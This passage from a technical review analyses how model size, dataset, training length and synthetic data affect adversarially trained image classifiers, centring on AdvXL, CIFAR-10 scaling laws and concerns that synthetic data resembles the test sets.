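- Vectors from the text encoder. The developer feeds it a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfish" for each class and uses the resulting vectors as the weights. The model can then classify ImageNet photographs before any fine-tuning, because this is zero-shot classification written as a final layer. It also needs the learned map that takes the image encoder's output to vectors of the same length as the text encoder's.

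Wang and colleagues do not say which starting values they used, and their repository's instructions explain how to test the published models but not how to train them. The choice could affect robustness, since Hua and colleagues found that, on smaller datasets, a robust network kept more of its robustness when they trained the final layer before fine-tuning the rest. Thirty epochs on 1.28 million images may make the starting values less important, but there is no published comparison for AdvXL.

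The sizes of the published files show that the final models don't include the text encoder. The file for the smaller model, in UCSC-VLAA's *AdvXL-ViT-H14*, is 2.53 GB, or about 632 million parameters at four bytes each. That is the usual size of a ViT-H image encoder alone, and it confirms that the figure of 304 million in Wang and colleagues' paper is a mistake. The file in UCSC-VLAA's *AdvXL-ViT-g14* is 4.05 GB, or about 1,013 million parameters, which again leaves no room for a text encoder.

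The finished models can therefore name only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but their features still fit CLIP's text vectors fairly well. Malik and colleagues kept the robust encoders fixed and trained a single matrix W to turn their features into CLIP image vectors, minimizing the squared distance on a subset of ImageNet:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\phi_c(x_i)-W\phi_r(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ_c is CLIP's image encoder, φ_r is the robust encoder, and B is the batch size. The combined model could then perform zero-shot classification with CLIP's text encoder. Under PGD-10 at 1/255, the two AdvXL models kept most of their robustness on several datasets, while a robust ViT-B and a robust ResNet-101 trained only on ImageNet fell below 60% on all of them. Learning from captions may have helped, but the AdvXL models were also much larger and had trained on far more images.

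### The compute behind the text encoder

Wang and colleagues' compute totals leave out the text encoder. For the ViT-L trained on LAION-400M, the image encoder uses 7.81 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs in pretraining and 0.95 × 10¹⁰ in fine-tuning. The sum, 8.76 × 10¹⁰, matches the listed 8.8. Running the Large text encoder on 2.56 billion captions would add at most 0.9 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs at 32 tokens per caption, and about 0.2 × 10¹⁰ at 8 tokens.

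The totals also leave out the computation that produced the text encoder. Li and colleagues trained it together with an ordinary image encoder, using the web datasets LAION-400M for smaller models and LAION-2B or DataComp-1B for larger ones. In their comparison with earlier work, Wang and colleagues mark Singh and colleagues' models as pretrained and note that the total excludes that pretraining. They do not mark their own models this way, although these also depend on earlier training.

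The omitted compute can be large. By the method used for the AdvXL totals, pretraining Li and colleagues' ViT-H/14 took about 30 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs for the image encoder alone, about three-quarters of the 39.6 × 10¹⁰ listed for AdvXL's ViT-H. Wang and colleagues do not identify the exact text encoder they used, so this figure is only a rough guide. The same pretraining run also produced a useful image encoder, and anyone can download both encoders.

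A group that had to train its own text encoder could probably do so with much less compute. Li and colleagues' basic schedule uses 2.56 billion pairs with small images, then 144 million at full size. For a Base model at 112 pixels, the image encoder uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, or 2% of the total for AdvXL's ViT-g. The Base text encoder worked as well as the Huge one for a ViT-L, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with their larger image encoders.

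## Effect of model size, dataset and training length

AdvXL can use labels on small datasets and captions on large ones, so the same two-stage method works on datasets of a million to a billion images. Wang and colleagues compared eight combinations of model, dataset and training length. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 ranged from 52.5% for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K to 68.2% for a ViT-H pretrained on DataComp-1B.

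### The eight runs

Every run ended with the same fine-tuning on 38.4 million ImageNet-1K samples at 224 pixels with PGD-3. The sample counts in the table cover pretraining only and include repeats. The compute figures cover both stages, are in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, and count forward passes the same way as before.

| Model | Pretraining data | Samples | Pixels per side | Compute | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
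|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 112 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 112 | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 84 | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
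| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 112 | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 84 | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Besides using a larger model, the ViT-H runs differ from the others in using two attack steps per image in pretraining instead of one, and patches of 14 pixels instead of 16.

The paper's text gives the robustness gain from ViT-B to ViT-L as 1.8 points, but these results show a gain of 2.2. The text also describes ViT-L and ViT-H as about two and four times the size of ViT-B, but they have about 3.5 and 7 times as many parameters.

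Wang and colleagues report one run per row, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also tested all eight models with PGD-20 only, which can be misleading when models differ in size. Debenedetti and colleagues found that their largest XCiT beat the medium-sized one under PGD-10, by 52.2% to 51.5%, but reached only 43.8% under AutoAttack. Training it with two attack steps instead of one raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.6%. AdvXL models are less likely to have this problem because their training finishes with three-step attacks.

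### Changing one factor at a time

Only three pairs of runs differ in a single factor:

- **Model size.** On ImageNet-1K, replacing ViT-B with ViT-L added 2.2 points of robust accuracy for 3.4 times the compute.
- **Dataset.** For ViT-L, pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K added 1.4 points, with the same number of samples and the same compute.
- **Training length.** For ViT-L on ImageNet-21K, increasing pretraining from 256 million to 789 million samples added another 2.2 points and doubled the compute.

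Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made the ViT-L more robust than pretraining on ImageNet-1K, even though ImageNet-1K supplies the test classes. With 256 million samples, the model processes each ImageNet-1K photograph 200 times, but each ImageNet-21K photograph only about 20 times. Only about a tenth of the ImageNet-21K images come from ImageNet-1K, so far fewer of the ViT-L's pretraining samples showed the test classes when it was trained on the larger dataset.

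Ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-21K brought no such benefit in Singh and colleagues' tests. The extra images may help only if the model also learns to resist attacks on them. The evidence is thin, however, because the 1.4-point gain comes from a single pair of runs, and the two groups used different networks and training recipes.

It is also unclear whether the benefit of longer training depends on having more data, and by how much. Wang and colleagues report diminishing gains from longer training of a ViT-L on ImageNet-1K, but they give no figures to compare with the 2.2-point gain on ImageNet-21K.

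### Larger models need more data

On ImageNet-1K, the ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than the ViT-L, though it used more than three times the compute. That difference is too small to mean much, because even a test on all 50,000 validation images would give each figure a standard error of about 0.2 points, before counting variation between training runs. On ImageNet-21K, with the longer schedule, the ViT-H led by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need larger datasets to reach their potential.

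Clean accuracy did not follow this pattern. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H raised it by 1.7 points when training on ImageNet-1K and by 1.8 when training on ImageNet-21K. The larger model therefore improved accuracy on unaltered images even with the small dataset, and fell short only on attacked ones. The ViT-H may have memorized the correct labels for attacked versions of photographs it had seen 200 times, without learning to resist attacks on new ones. Accuracy on attacked training images would help test this, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

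The comparison on ImageNet-21K probably understates the benefit of the larger model. The ViT-H trained on 84-pixel images, which gave it 36 patch tokens per image, while the ViT-L had 49. When Wang and colleagues cut a ViT-B from 49 tokens to 36, its robust accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Larger models lose less from small images in ordinary training, but the ViT-H was still at a disadvantage. Its second attack step is unlikely to have made up for this, since an extra step in pretraining had almost no effect on the ViT-B's robustness.

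The dataset and the training length changed together, which is a harder problem. No ViT-H run used 256 million samples from ImageNet-21K, so ViT-H's larger lead could come from the variety of the images, the longer training, or both.

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) separates the effect of dataset size from that of training length by training ordinary CLIP models of several sizes on three billion samples each, drawn from LAION subsets of different sizes. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy (%) over 35 tasks.

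| Model | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 51.6 |

The ViT-L's lead grew from 2.2 points with the smallest dataset (80 million pairs) to 5.4 with the middle one (400 million), but fell to 4.7 with two billion. The initial increase suggests that more varied data can help a larger model more than a smaller one, even without longer training. The models saw each image nearly 40 times with 80 million pairs, but only seven or eight times with 400 million. Heavy repetition seems to hold back the larger model most, which would fit the ViT-H's weak result on ImageNet-1K.

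### Robust accuracy gained per unit of compute

A convenient way to compare the runs is by the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute:

$$s=\frac{A_2-A_1}{\log_{10}(C_2/C_1)}$$

A is robust accuracy and C is compute. The logarithm makes each doubling count equally. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* gives some support for this choice, since it found that across 36 vision models, robustness to random noise, masks and other changes made without gradients rose with the logarithm of both dataset size and model size.

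On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-B to ViT-H took 11 times the compute and raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, so s, the gain per tenfold increase in compute, is 2.4/1.06, or about 2.3 points. Going from the same ViT-B to the ViT-H pretrained on DataComp-1B took 77 times the compute and raised robust accuracy by 15.7 points, so s is 15.7/1.89, or about 8.3 points.

Of the 15.7 points, 13.3 came from moving the same ViT-H from ImageNet-1K to DataComp-1B, which took 6.8 times the compute. The remaining 2.4 points understate the effect of model size, because size matters more when there is more data, so the split depends on which change comes first. Wang and colleagues did not pretrain a ViT-B on DataComp-1B, which would have shown how much of the gain needs a large model.

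The average gain of eight points per tenfold increase in compute comes from one scaling path and depends on the developer continuing to find larger datasets. Switching from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K provides part of that gain without extra compute.

### Choosing between a larger model and more images

Two of the runs used almost the same amount of compute. The ViT-H on ImageNet-21K used 8.1 units and reached 60.5% robust accuracy. The ViT-L on LAION-400M used 8.8 units and reached 62.2%, with half as many parameters and more than three times as many samples. It was also 1.5 points more accurate on clean images. At this level of compute, training on more web images worked better than training a larger model, and the smaller model also takes less compute to run after training.

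The choice is even clearer at a smaller budget, where the ViT-L with the longer ImageNet-21K schedule beat the ViT-H on ImageNet-1K by 3.4 points with 40% less compute.

AdvXL does not have an advantage at every compute budget. The Swin-L that held the earlier record used 5.3 units of compute, all on full-size ImageNet-1K images, and reached 59.6% under AutoAttack. The AdvXL ViT-H trained on ImageNet-1K used slightly more compute but reached only 54.9%, even though it was tested with a weaker attack. Pretraining with little compute per image makes it practical to process billions of images, but this is of little use if the dataset has only 1.28 million.

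### LAION-400M and DataComp-1B

The largest gain in robust accuracy in the table is 6.0 points, from the ViT-L trained on LAION-400M to the ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B. The model, web dataset, number of samples, image size and number of attack steps all changed between the two, and Wang and colleagues never trained the same model on each dataset.

The other runs allow a rough estimate of the better dataset's contribution. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K. For the ViT-L, each tenfold increase in samples came with a gain of 4.5 to 7.6 points, so doubling the samples should add 1.4 to 2.3. If these effects add up, which they may not, about two points remain for the better dataset.

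Results from ordinary training make such a difference plausible. When Li and colleagues trained a ViT-H/14 with the same schedule on two web datasets, it reached 77.9% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with LAION-2B and 81.5% with DataComp-1B, the smaller dataset. With a longer fine-tuning schedule, the difference shrank from 3.6 points to 2.7. Careful filtering therefore seems to matter as well as the number of images, and a developer who repeated AdvXL with a billion less carefully filtered images might not get 68.2%.

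### The final models under AutoAttack

To compare their models with earlier work, Wang and colleagues tested the ViT-H and ViT-g with AutoAttack at 4/255, after the final stage at 336 pixels.

| Model | Parameters | Samples, all stages | Compute | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 384 million | 5.3 | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 384 million | 5.3 | 78.9 | 59.6 |
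| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 632 million | 5.16 billion | 39.6 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | 5.16 billion | 63.4 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The ViT-H's size is the corrected figure, which Malik and colleagues also list.

The ViT-g beat the Swin-L by 11.4 points with 12 times the compute, but the ViT-H beat it by 10.2 points with only 7.5 times the compute. Some of this lead may come from the larger images. Singh and colleagues' largest ConvNeXt gained 1.7 points just from being tested at a higher resolution than it was trained on.

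The last stage, at 336 pixels, was a good use of compute: it added only about 2.5% to the ViT-H's total compute and probably raised robust accuracy by more than 1.6 points. Robust accuracy was 68.2% under PGD-20 before the stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, after it, although the two figures may come from different test images.

The step from ViT-H to ViT-g is the clearest test of model size on web data, because both models have the same patch size and training schedule. It added 1.2 points of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy, but required another 23.8 units of compute, which is 4.5 times the Swin-L's total. The gain is 5.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, below the average of 8.3 along the whole path. A lower return is expected when only the model grows, and the ViT-g saw no more images than the ViT-H.

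The 1.2 points amount to 60 of the 5,000 test images. Each score has a standard error of about 0.65 points from the choice of images. Both models were tested on the same images, so the difference between them is more reliable than the separate scores.

The ViT-g also did slightly better than the ViT-H on another task. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests both models as image encoders for LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input. Under attacks at 4/255, the captioning score on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, was 92.1 with the ViT-H and 95.5 with the ViT-g. On OKVQA, a set of questions about images, the scores were 39.4 and 39.9. A smaller adversarially trained model, the ViT-B, scored only 53.5 on COCO and 31.9 on OKVQA, so most of the improvement came between the ViT-B and the ViT-H.

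Wang and colleagues published the weights of only these two models. Other groups can retest the two models, but would have to repeat the training to check the scaling runs.

The ViT-g no longer has the highest published result. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack by training on synthetic images.

### Vision transformers and ConvNeXts

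Wang and colleagues chose ViTs for their largest runs after comparing them with ConvNeXts at two scales. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-20.

| Models and pretraining data | ViT, clean (%) | ConvNeXt, clean (%) | ViT, PGD-20 (%) | ConvNeXt, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, ImageNet-1K | 73.0 | 73.9 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Large models, LAION-400M | 80.5 | 77.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 |

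The ConvNeXt led the ViT by 1.7 points at the smaller scale, but the ViT led by 3.7 points at the larger scale. The smaller-scale result agrees with Singh and colleagues, who found that ConvNeXts with a convolutional stem were the most robust models against l-infinity attacks across a range of sizes. They did all of their adversarial training on ImageNet-1K.

The models in the second comparison differ in size. ViT-L has about 304 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L has 198 million, whereas ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B both have slightly under 90 million. A forward pass of ViT-L also takes about 1.8 times as much computation as one of ConvNeXt-L. At eight points per tenfold increase in compute, this extra computation alone could account for about two of the 3.7 points.

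The ConvNeXt-L result is also surprisingly poor. Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture on ImageNet-1K alone, at full size, reaching 78.0% clean accuracy and 58.5% under AutoAttack. If the AdvXL version followed the ViT-L's schedule, it used about 4.9 units of compute, close to the earlier model's 5.3. The AdvXL version therefore gained nothing from 2.56 billion web samples, whereas the ViT-L gained 7.5 points over its own ImageNet-1K run.

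The problem may lie in the settings for web data, which came from a recipe developed mainly for ViTs, rather than in the small images. Small images could hurt a ConvNeXt more because it shrinks its grid in stages, so a 112-pixel image leaves only about three positions per side in the last stage, while a ViT keeps its full grid of patches throughout. But Li and colleagues found that, in ordinary CLIP training, a ConvNeXt-T stayed within 1.5 points of its full-size accuracy with images as small as 112 pixels, and the larger ConvNeXt-B did so with images as small as 96. AdvXL's own ConvNeXt-B also did reasonably well with 112-pixel pretraining.

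These results are a good reason to use ViTs with AdvXL as it stands, but weak evidence that ConvNeXts benefit less from scale in general, because the model, the dataset and the training length all changed between the two comparisons. A ConvNeXt-L trained with AdvXL on ImageNet-1K would show whether the larger model or the web data caused the reversal.

### Whether the gains were levelling off

Wang and colleagues observed no saturation point, even when the ViT-H processed 20 times as many samples as in the default schedule. But their runs could hardly have revealed one, because they trained the ViT-H on DataComp-1B for only one length. Finding the point where longer training stops helping requires training one model on one dataset for at least three different lengths.

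Only the two ViT-L runs on ImageNet-21K isolate training length, and two runs cannot show whether longer training has diminishing returns. Tripling the samples on ImageNet-21K added 2.2 points. Roughly tripling them again while switching to LAION-400M added 3.9, but that gain includes the effect of the new data, which could hide a smaller benefit from the longer training.

The number of passes over the data gives better reason to expect further gains. The largest run went through DataComp-1B fewer than four times, whereas Wang and colleagues saw diminishing returns with 200 passes over ImageNet-1K, so repetition is unlikely to have limited the gains yet. Clean accuracy is less encouraging, since it stayed at 83.9% when the model grew from 632 million to one billion parameters.

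A proper test would vary each factor separately over many runs, as *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) does on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. On web data, even one more ViT-H run with half as many samples would use about 20 units of compute, nearly four times as much as the Swin-L.

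## Scaling laws and synthetic training images

There is a mathematical reason to expect robust models to need more training images than ordinary ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that they do for a very simple kind of data, in which each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes:

$$x = y\,\theta^{*} + \sigma z,\qquad y\in\{-1,+1\},\quad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

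Here y is the class and θ* is a fixed pattern whose entries are about 1 in size. Examples of one class contain the pattern and examples of the other contain its negative, with random noise of size σ added to every entry. The noise can be much larger than the pattern's entries, with σ up to a small constant times d to the power ¼.

A single labelled example is enough to classify this kind of data with at most 1% error. The classifier multiplies each entry of a new example by the matching entry of the labelled one and adds up the products. The labelled example is very noisy, but over thousands of entries the noise mostly cancels. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by shifting each entry of the new example against the sign of the matching entry in the labelled one, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic.

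Suppose d is 10,000, the pattern's entries are all 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker may move each entry by 0.5. With a template made from one example, the correct class wins by a margin of about 10,000, give or take 2,600. The attack reduces that margin by about 20,000, so nearly every attacked example is misclassified. A template averaged over ten examples contains less noise for the attacker to use, so the attack reduces the margin by only about 7,500, and the error rate under attack falls below 1%.

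In general, the number of examples needed grows with ε²√d, where ε is the attacker's limit. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no training method can do much better, since any classifier trained on fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples is wrong on about half of attacked examples, no better than guessing. For a fixed ε, robustness therefore takes roughly √d times as much data as ordinary accuracy.

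Photographs are not Gaussian noise around a pattern, so the formula cannot predict how many examples ImageNet needs. The gap also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every entry is 1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. A classifier can undo small attacks on such data by rounding each entry, and then it needs no extra examples.

CIFAR-10 looks more like the difficult case. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide ResNet that fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. AdvXL's ViT-H may have had the same problem on ImageNet-1K.

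### Unlabelled and generated images

The extra images do not need human labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used self-training, in which an ordinary classifier learns from the labelled images and labels the rest, and a robust classifier then trains on all of them. In the Gaussian model, a classifier trained on a handful of labelled examples is usually right, so its labels are accurate enough to average over. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training in this model reaches high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary accuracy requires.

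*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images from a web collection to CIFAR-10 and beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five points. On a dataset of house numbers, it removed the labels from a set of extra images, and the gain in robust accuracy from adding them was within one point of the gain with labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images brought over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

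*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) avoided the need for new photographs by training image generators on the original training set alone and using their output as extra training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with a newer diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. It reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a record at the time.

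Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), measured how much the generated images contribute. They trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of real images and 50 million generated ones, keeping training length fixed. They evaluated robust accuracy with 40-step PGD at 8/255.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
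|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| All | 94.4 | 73.6 |

The generator was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. Its images probably help because the classifier trains on far fewer repeats and cannot memorize the correct label for each image.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Researchers can make as many training images as they like with a generator, so they can vary the dataset's size widely. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training that account for image quality.

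The experiments used eight wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run, so a larger dataset always meant more new images. Training used ten-step attacks at 8/255 and the TRADES loss, which combines the error on clean images with a penalty for changes in the model's prediction under attack.

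The third variable was image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues measured it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They varied quality mainly by changing the number of steps the generator took. The same diffusion model had an FID of 35.5 with five steps and 1.8 with twenty, and the best generator reached 1.65.

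Their main formula gives the loss on test images for a model with N parameters, D training images and an FID of F. With the fitted values put in and the terms simplified, it is:

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a minimum loss that neither can lower. Worse images raise this minimum and shrink the second term, so generating more images helps less when the generator is poor. The formula predicted the loss well for two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it.

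For the largest model and 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms come to about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, and the last of these, the floor, makes up most of the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, which gives 71% for this model. Doubling the number of images would add about 1.2 points, and doubling the model's size would add about 0.7.

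### Dividing compute between the model and the data

The formula also shows how to spend a given amount of compute. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so a larger model leaves room for fewer images. The lowest loss comes from:

$$N^{*}\propto C^{\,a},\qquad D^{*}\propto C^{\,b},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta},\quad b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

C is the compute, and α and β are the exponents of N and D in the loss. Because α and β are nearly equal, a and b are both close to a half. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about three times as large and train on about three times as many images. Another method, which fits a line to the best run at each level of compute, gives somewhat more weight to model size. For the worst images, this method gives a = 0.73 and b = 0.27, because additional poor images help little.

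By this standard, the 267-million-parameter record model from Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter model on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than the larger model, and takes less than a third of the compute to run.

Their best model had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the original photographs. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which is rounded to 74% in the abstract. A model trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

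Wu, Song and colleagues soon broke the record, partly by changing the architecture, and reached 74.97% with a ViT-L and 50 million generated images. Compared with a ViT-B trained for 2,000 epochs, a larger model alone added 0.9 points, three times the training added 1.2, and a ViT-L with five times the training added 3.7. A scaling law fitted to wide ResNets can therefore be accurate for them but of little use for predicting what another network will reach with the same data.

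### The predicted ceiling and human performance

If the model and dataset were infinite and the generated images perfect, the loss would fall to the constant 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this accuracy would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Their best model used slightly more than 10²¹ operations.

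The ceiling is lower with existing generators. The same formula puts it at about 84% for the best one (FID 1.65) and about 70% for one with an FID of 14, however many images a developer makes. The 90% figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the data. A more complex formula, which fits even the worst images, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would convert to about 87% by the same method.

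To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best model. Three team members classified the attacked versions and then the originals, and did about a quarter worse on the attacked ones. Assuming they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

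The researchers used answers from the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network. Excluding all 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

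This is good evidence that nobody should expect 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but weaker evidence that the limit is 90%. All three viewers belonged to the research team, and their mistakes on the original images seem to account for three or four of the 9.5 points they missed. The attacks also targeted only one network. A more robust network would force the attacker to change the images differently, and people might find those images harder or easier to classify.

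### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The general advice to use a smaller model and more images fits the ImageNet results, where AdvXL's ViT-L trained on web images beat a ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21K with nearly the same compute. Image quality probably matters on ImageNet too.

The CIFAR-10 numbers do not carry over to ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and its attack limit is twice the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Bartoldson and colleagues list ViTs on ImageNet as still needing tests. Earlier work they cite found that small changes can mislead people on ImageNet photographs as well, but nobody has measured how many images become invalid at 4/255.

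A ceiling for ImageNet would also differ because clean accuracy is lower. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, since an image the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure under attack. AdvXL's ViT-g has 83.9% clean accuracy and keeps 85% of it under AutoAttack, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best model keeps 79%. Errors on unaltered images therefore make up a larger share of the remaining robust error on ImageNet.

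The formula doesn't handle web images well either. FID measures how closely images resemble the target dataset, so real web photographs can score badly because they show other subjects, even if they are very useful for pretraining.

Generated images are harder to use on ImageNet. A generator has to cover 1,000 classes in much more detail, and results from ordinary training suggest that it misses some of the variety. *Real-Fake* (2023) reports 76.0% accuracy for a classifier trained on ten times as many generated images as ImageNet has real ones, 3.6 points less than with the real images. According to *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023), an earlier group added generated images to the real ones and found that with more than about 4.8 million of them, a ResNet-50 did worse than with real images alone. A more varied set of generated images avoided this decline.

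Generated images do not give robustness by themselves. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) finds that, among models trained without adversarial training, those trained on generated images are significantly more vulnerable to attack than those trained on real ones. The benefit on CIFAR-10 comes from attacking the generated images during training.

### The ImageNet record with synthetic data

Despite these difficulties, Wu, Huang and colleagues reached a surprisingly high accuracy of 71.54% under AutoAttack after scaling up both the model and the amount of synthetic data in adversarial training on ImageNet. Earlier attempts with synthetic data had brought only limited improvements.

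Wu, Huang and colleagues saw the loss oscillate during training, found that the oscillations led to adversarial overfitting, and developed training strategies to reduce the problem. In adversarial overfitting, a model usually keeps improving on the attacked training images while it loses robustness on new ones. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting that can occur in one-step training. Generated images are the most effective known remedy for adversarial overfitting on CIFAR-10, so its appearance here suggests that adding images is not enough on ImageNet.

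The lead over AdvXL's ViT-g is 0.54 points, or 27 images if both groups used the standard 5,000. That is too small to show that synthetic images are better than web images, but the results do show that developers can reach about 71% in two quite different ways.

Accuracy alone does not show which approach takes less compute, since generating millions of large images and training the generator both require it. The generator's training data also matters. A generator trained only on ImageNet would add no outside photographs, as on CIFAR-10, whereas one trained on web images would add web data indirectly. The same applies to the classifier's starting weights. A fair comparison would have to count the compute and data used for the generated images, the generator, the starting weights and AdvXL's text encoder.

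The 71.54% still appears to be the highest published figure. More recent work with generated images has used much smaller models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 56.07% on ImageNet with a ConvNeXt-B and 55.16% with a ViT-B/16, both starting from pretrained weights.

Their idea is to use the generator as a teacher as well as a source of images. A diffusion model has to recognize what a noisy picture shows in order to clean it up, so its internal features carry information about the content. Huang and colleagues found that these features depend less on fine detail than those of a normally trained classifier and withstand very small attacks somewhat better. They added a term to the training loss:

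$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big)$$

The first part is the usual adversarial loss. The second rewards the classifier when its features for the attacked image, after passing through a small extra network g, point in the same direction as the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the clean image. The diffusion model stays frozen, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Compared with using the generated images alone, adding this term raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points for the ConvNeXt-B and 0.5 for the ViT-B, and clean accuracy by 1.5 and 2.3 points. Nobody has tried it on a model the size of ViT-g.

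### Do generated images resemble the test images too closely?

Many of the leading models for small images now depend on synthetic data. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, the third, fourth and fifth entries for CIFAR-100 all use 50 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-100 training set.

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that this inflates the scores. If a generator produces images in such numbers, some will happen to be very similar to images in the test set, and the classifier then in effect trains on near-copies of its exam questions. They compared images by their features rather than pixel by pixel, and report three findings:

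- The synthetic datasets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images are.
- The test images that gain the most robustness from synthetic data are those with the closest matches in it.
- Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

The last finding is the most striking, but one percent of 50 million is still 500,000 images, ten times the original training set and as many as Carmon and colleagues added. The selection also used the test images, which developers may not do. The finding shows that the most similar images are sufficient, but not whether the other 99% would do nearly as well without them. Testing this would require removing the most similar images and training on the rest.

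The similarity can also be seen as an advantage. A generator trained only on the training set had no access to the test images, so it can't have copied them. Its images resemble them because both come from the same kind of source, as training data should. Wu, Song and colleagues say their method works because the generated images bring the training distribution closer to the test distribution.

Both views can be partly right, since the test scores may fairly measure robustness on new images just like those in CIFAR-10 but overstate it on photographs from elsewhere. A newly collected test set would help to separate the two. The objection may matter less on ImageNet, where the space of possible images is much larger and a close match is less likely to occur by chance, but the 71.54% result should be checked in the same way.

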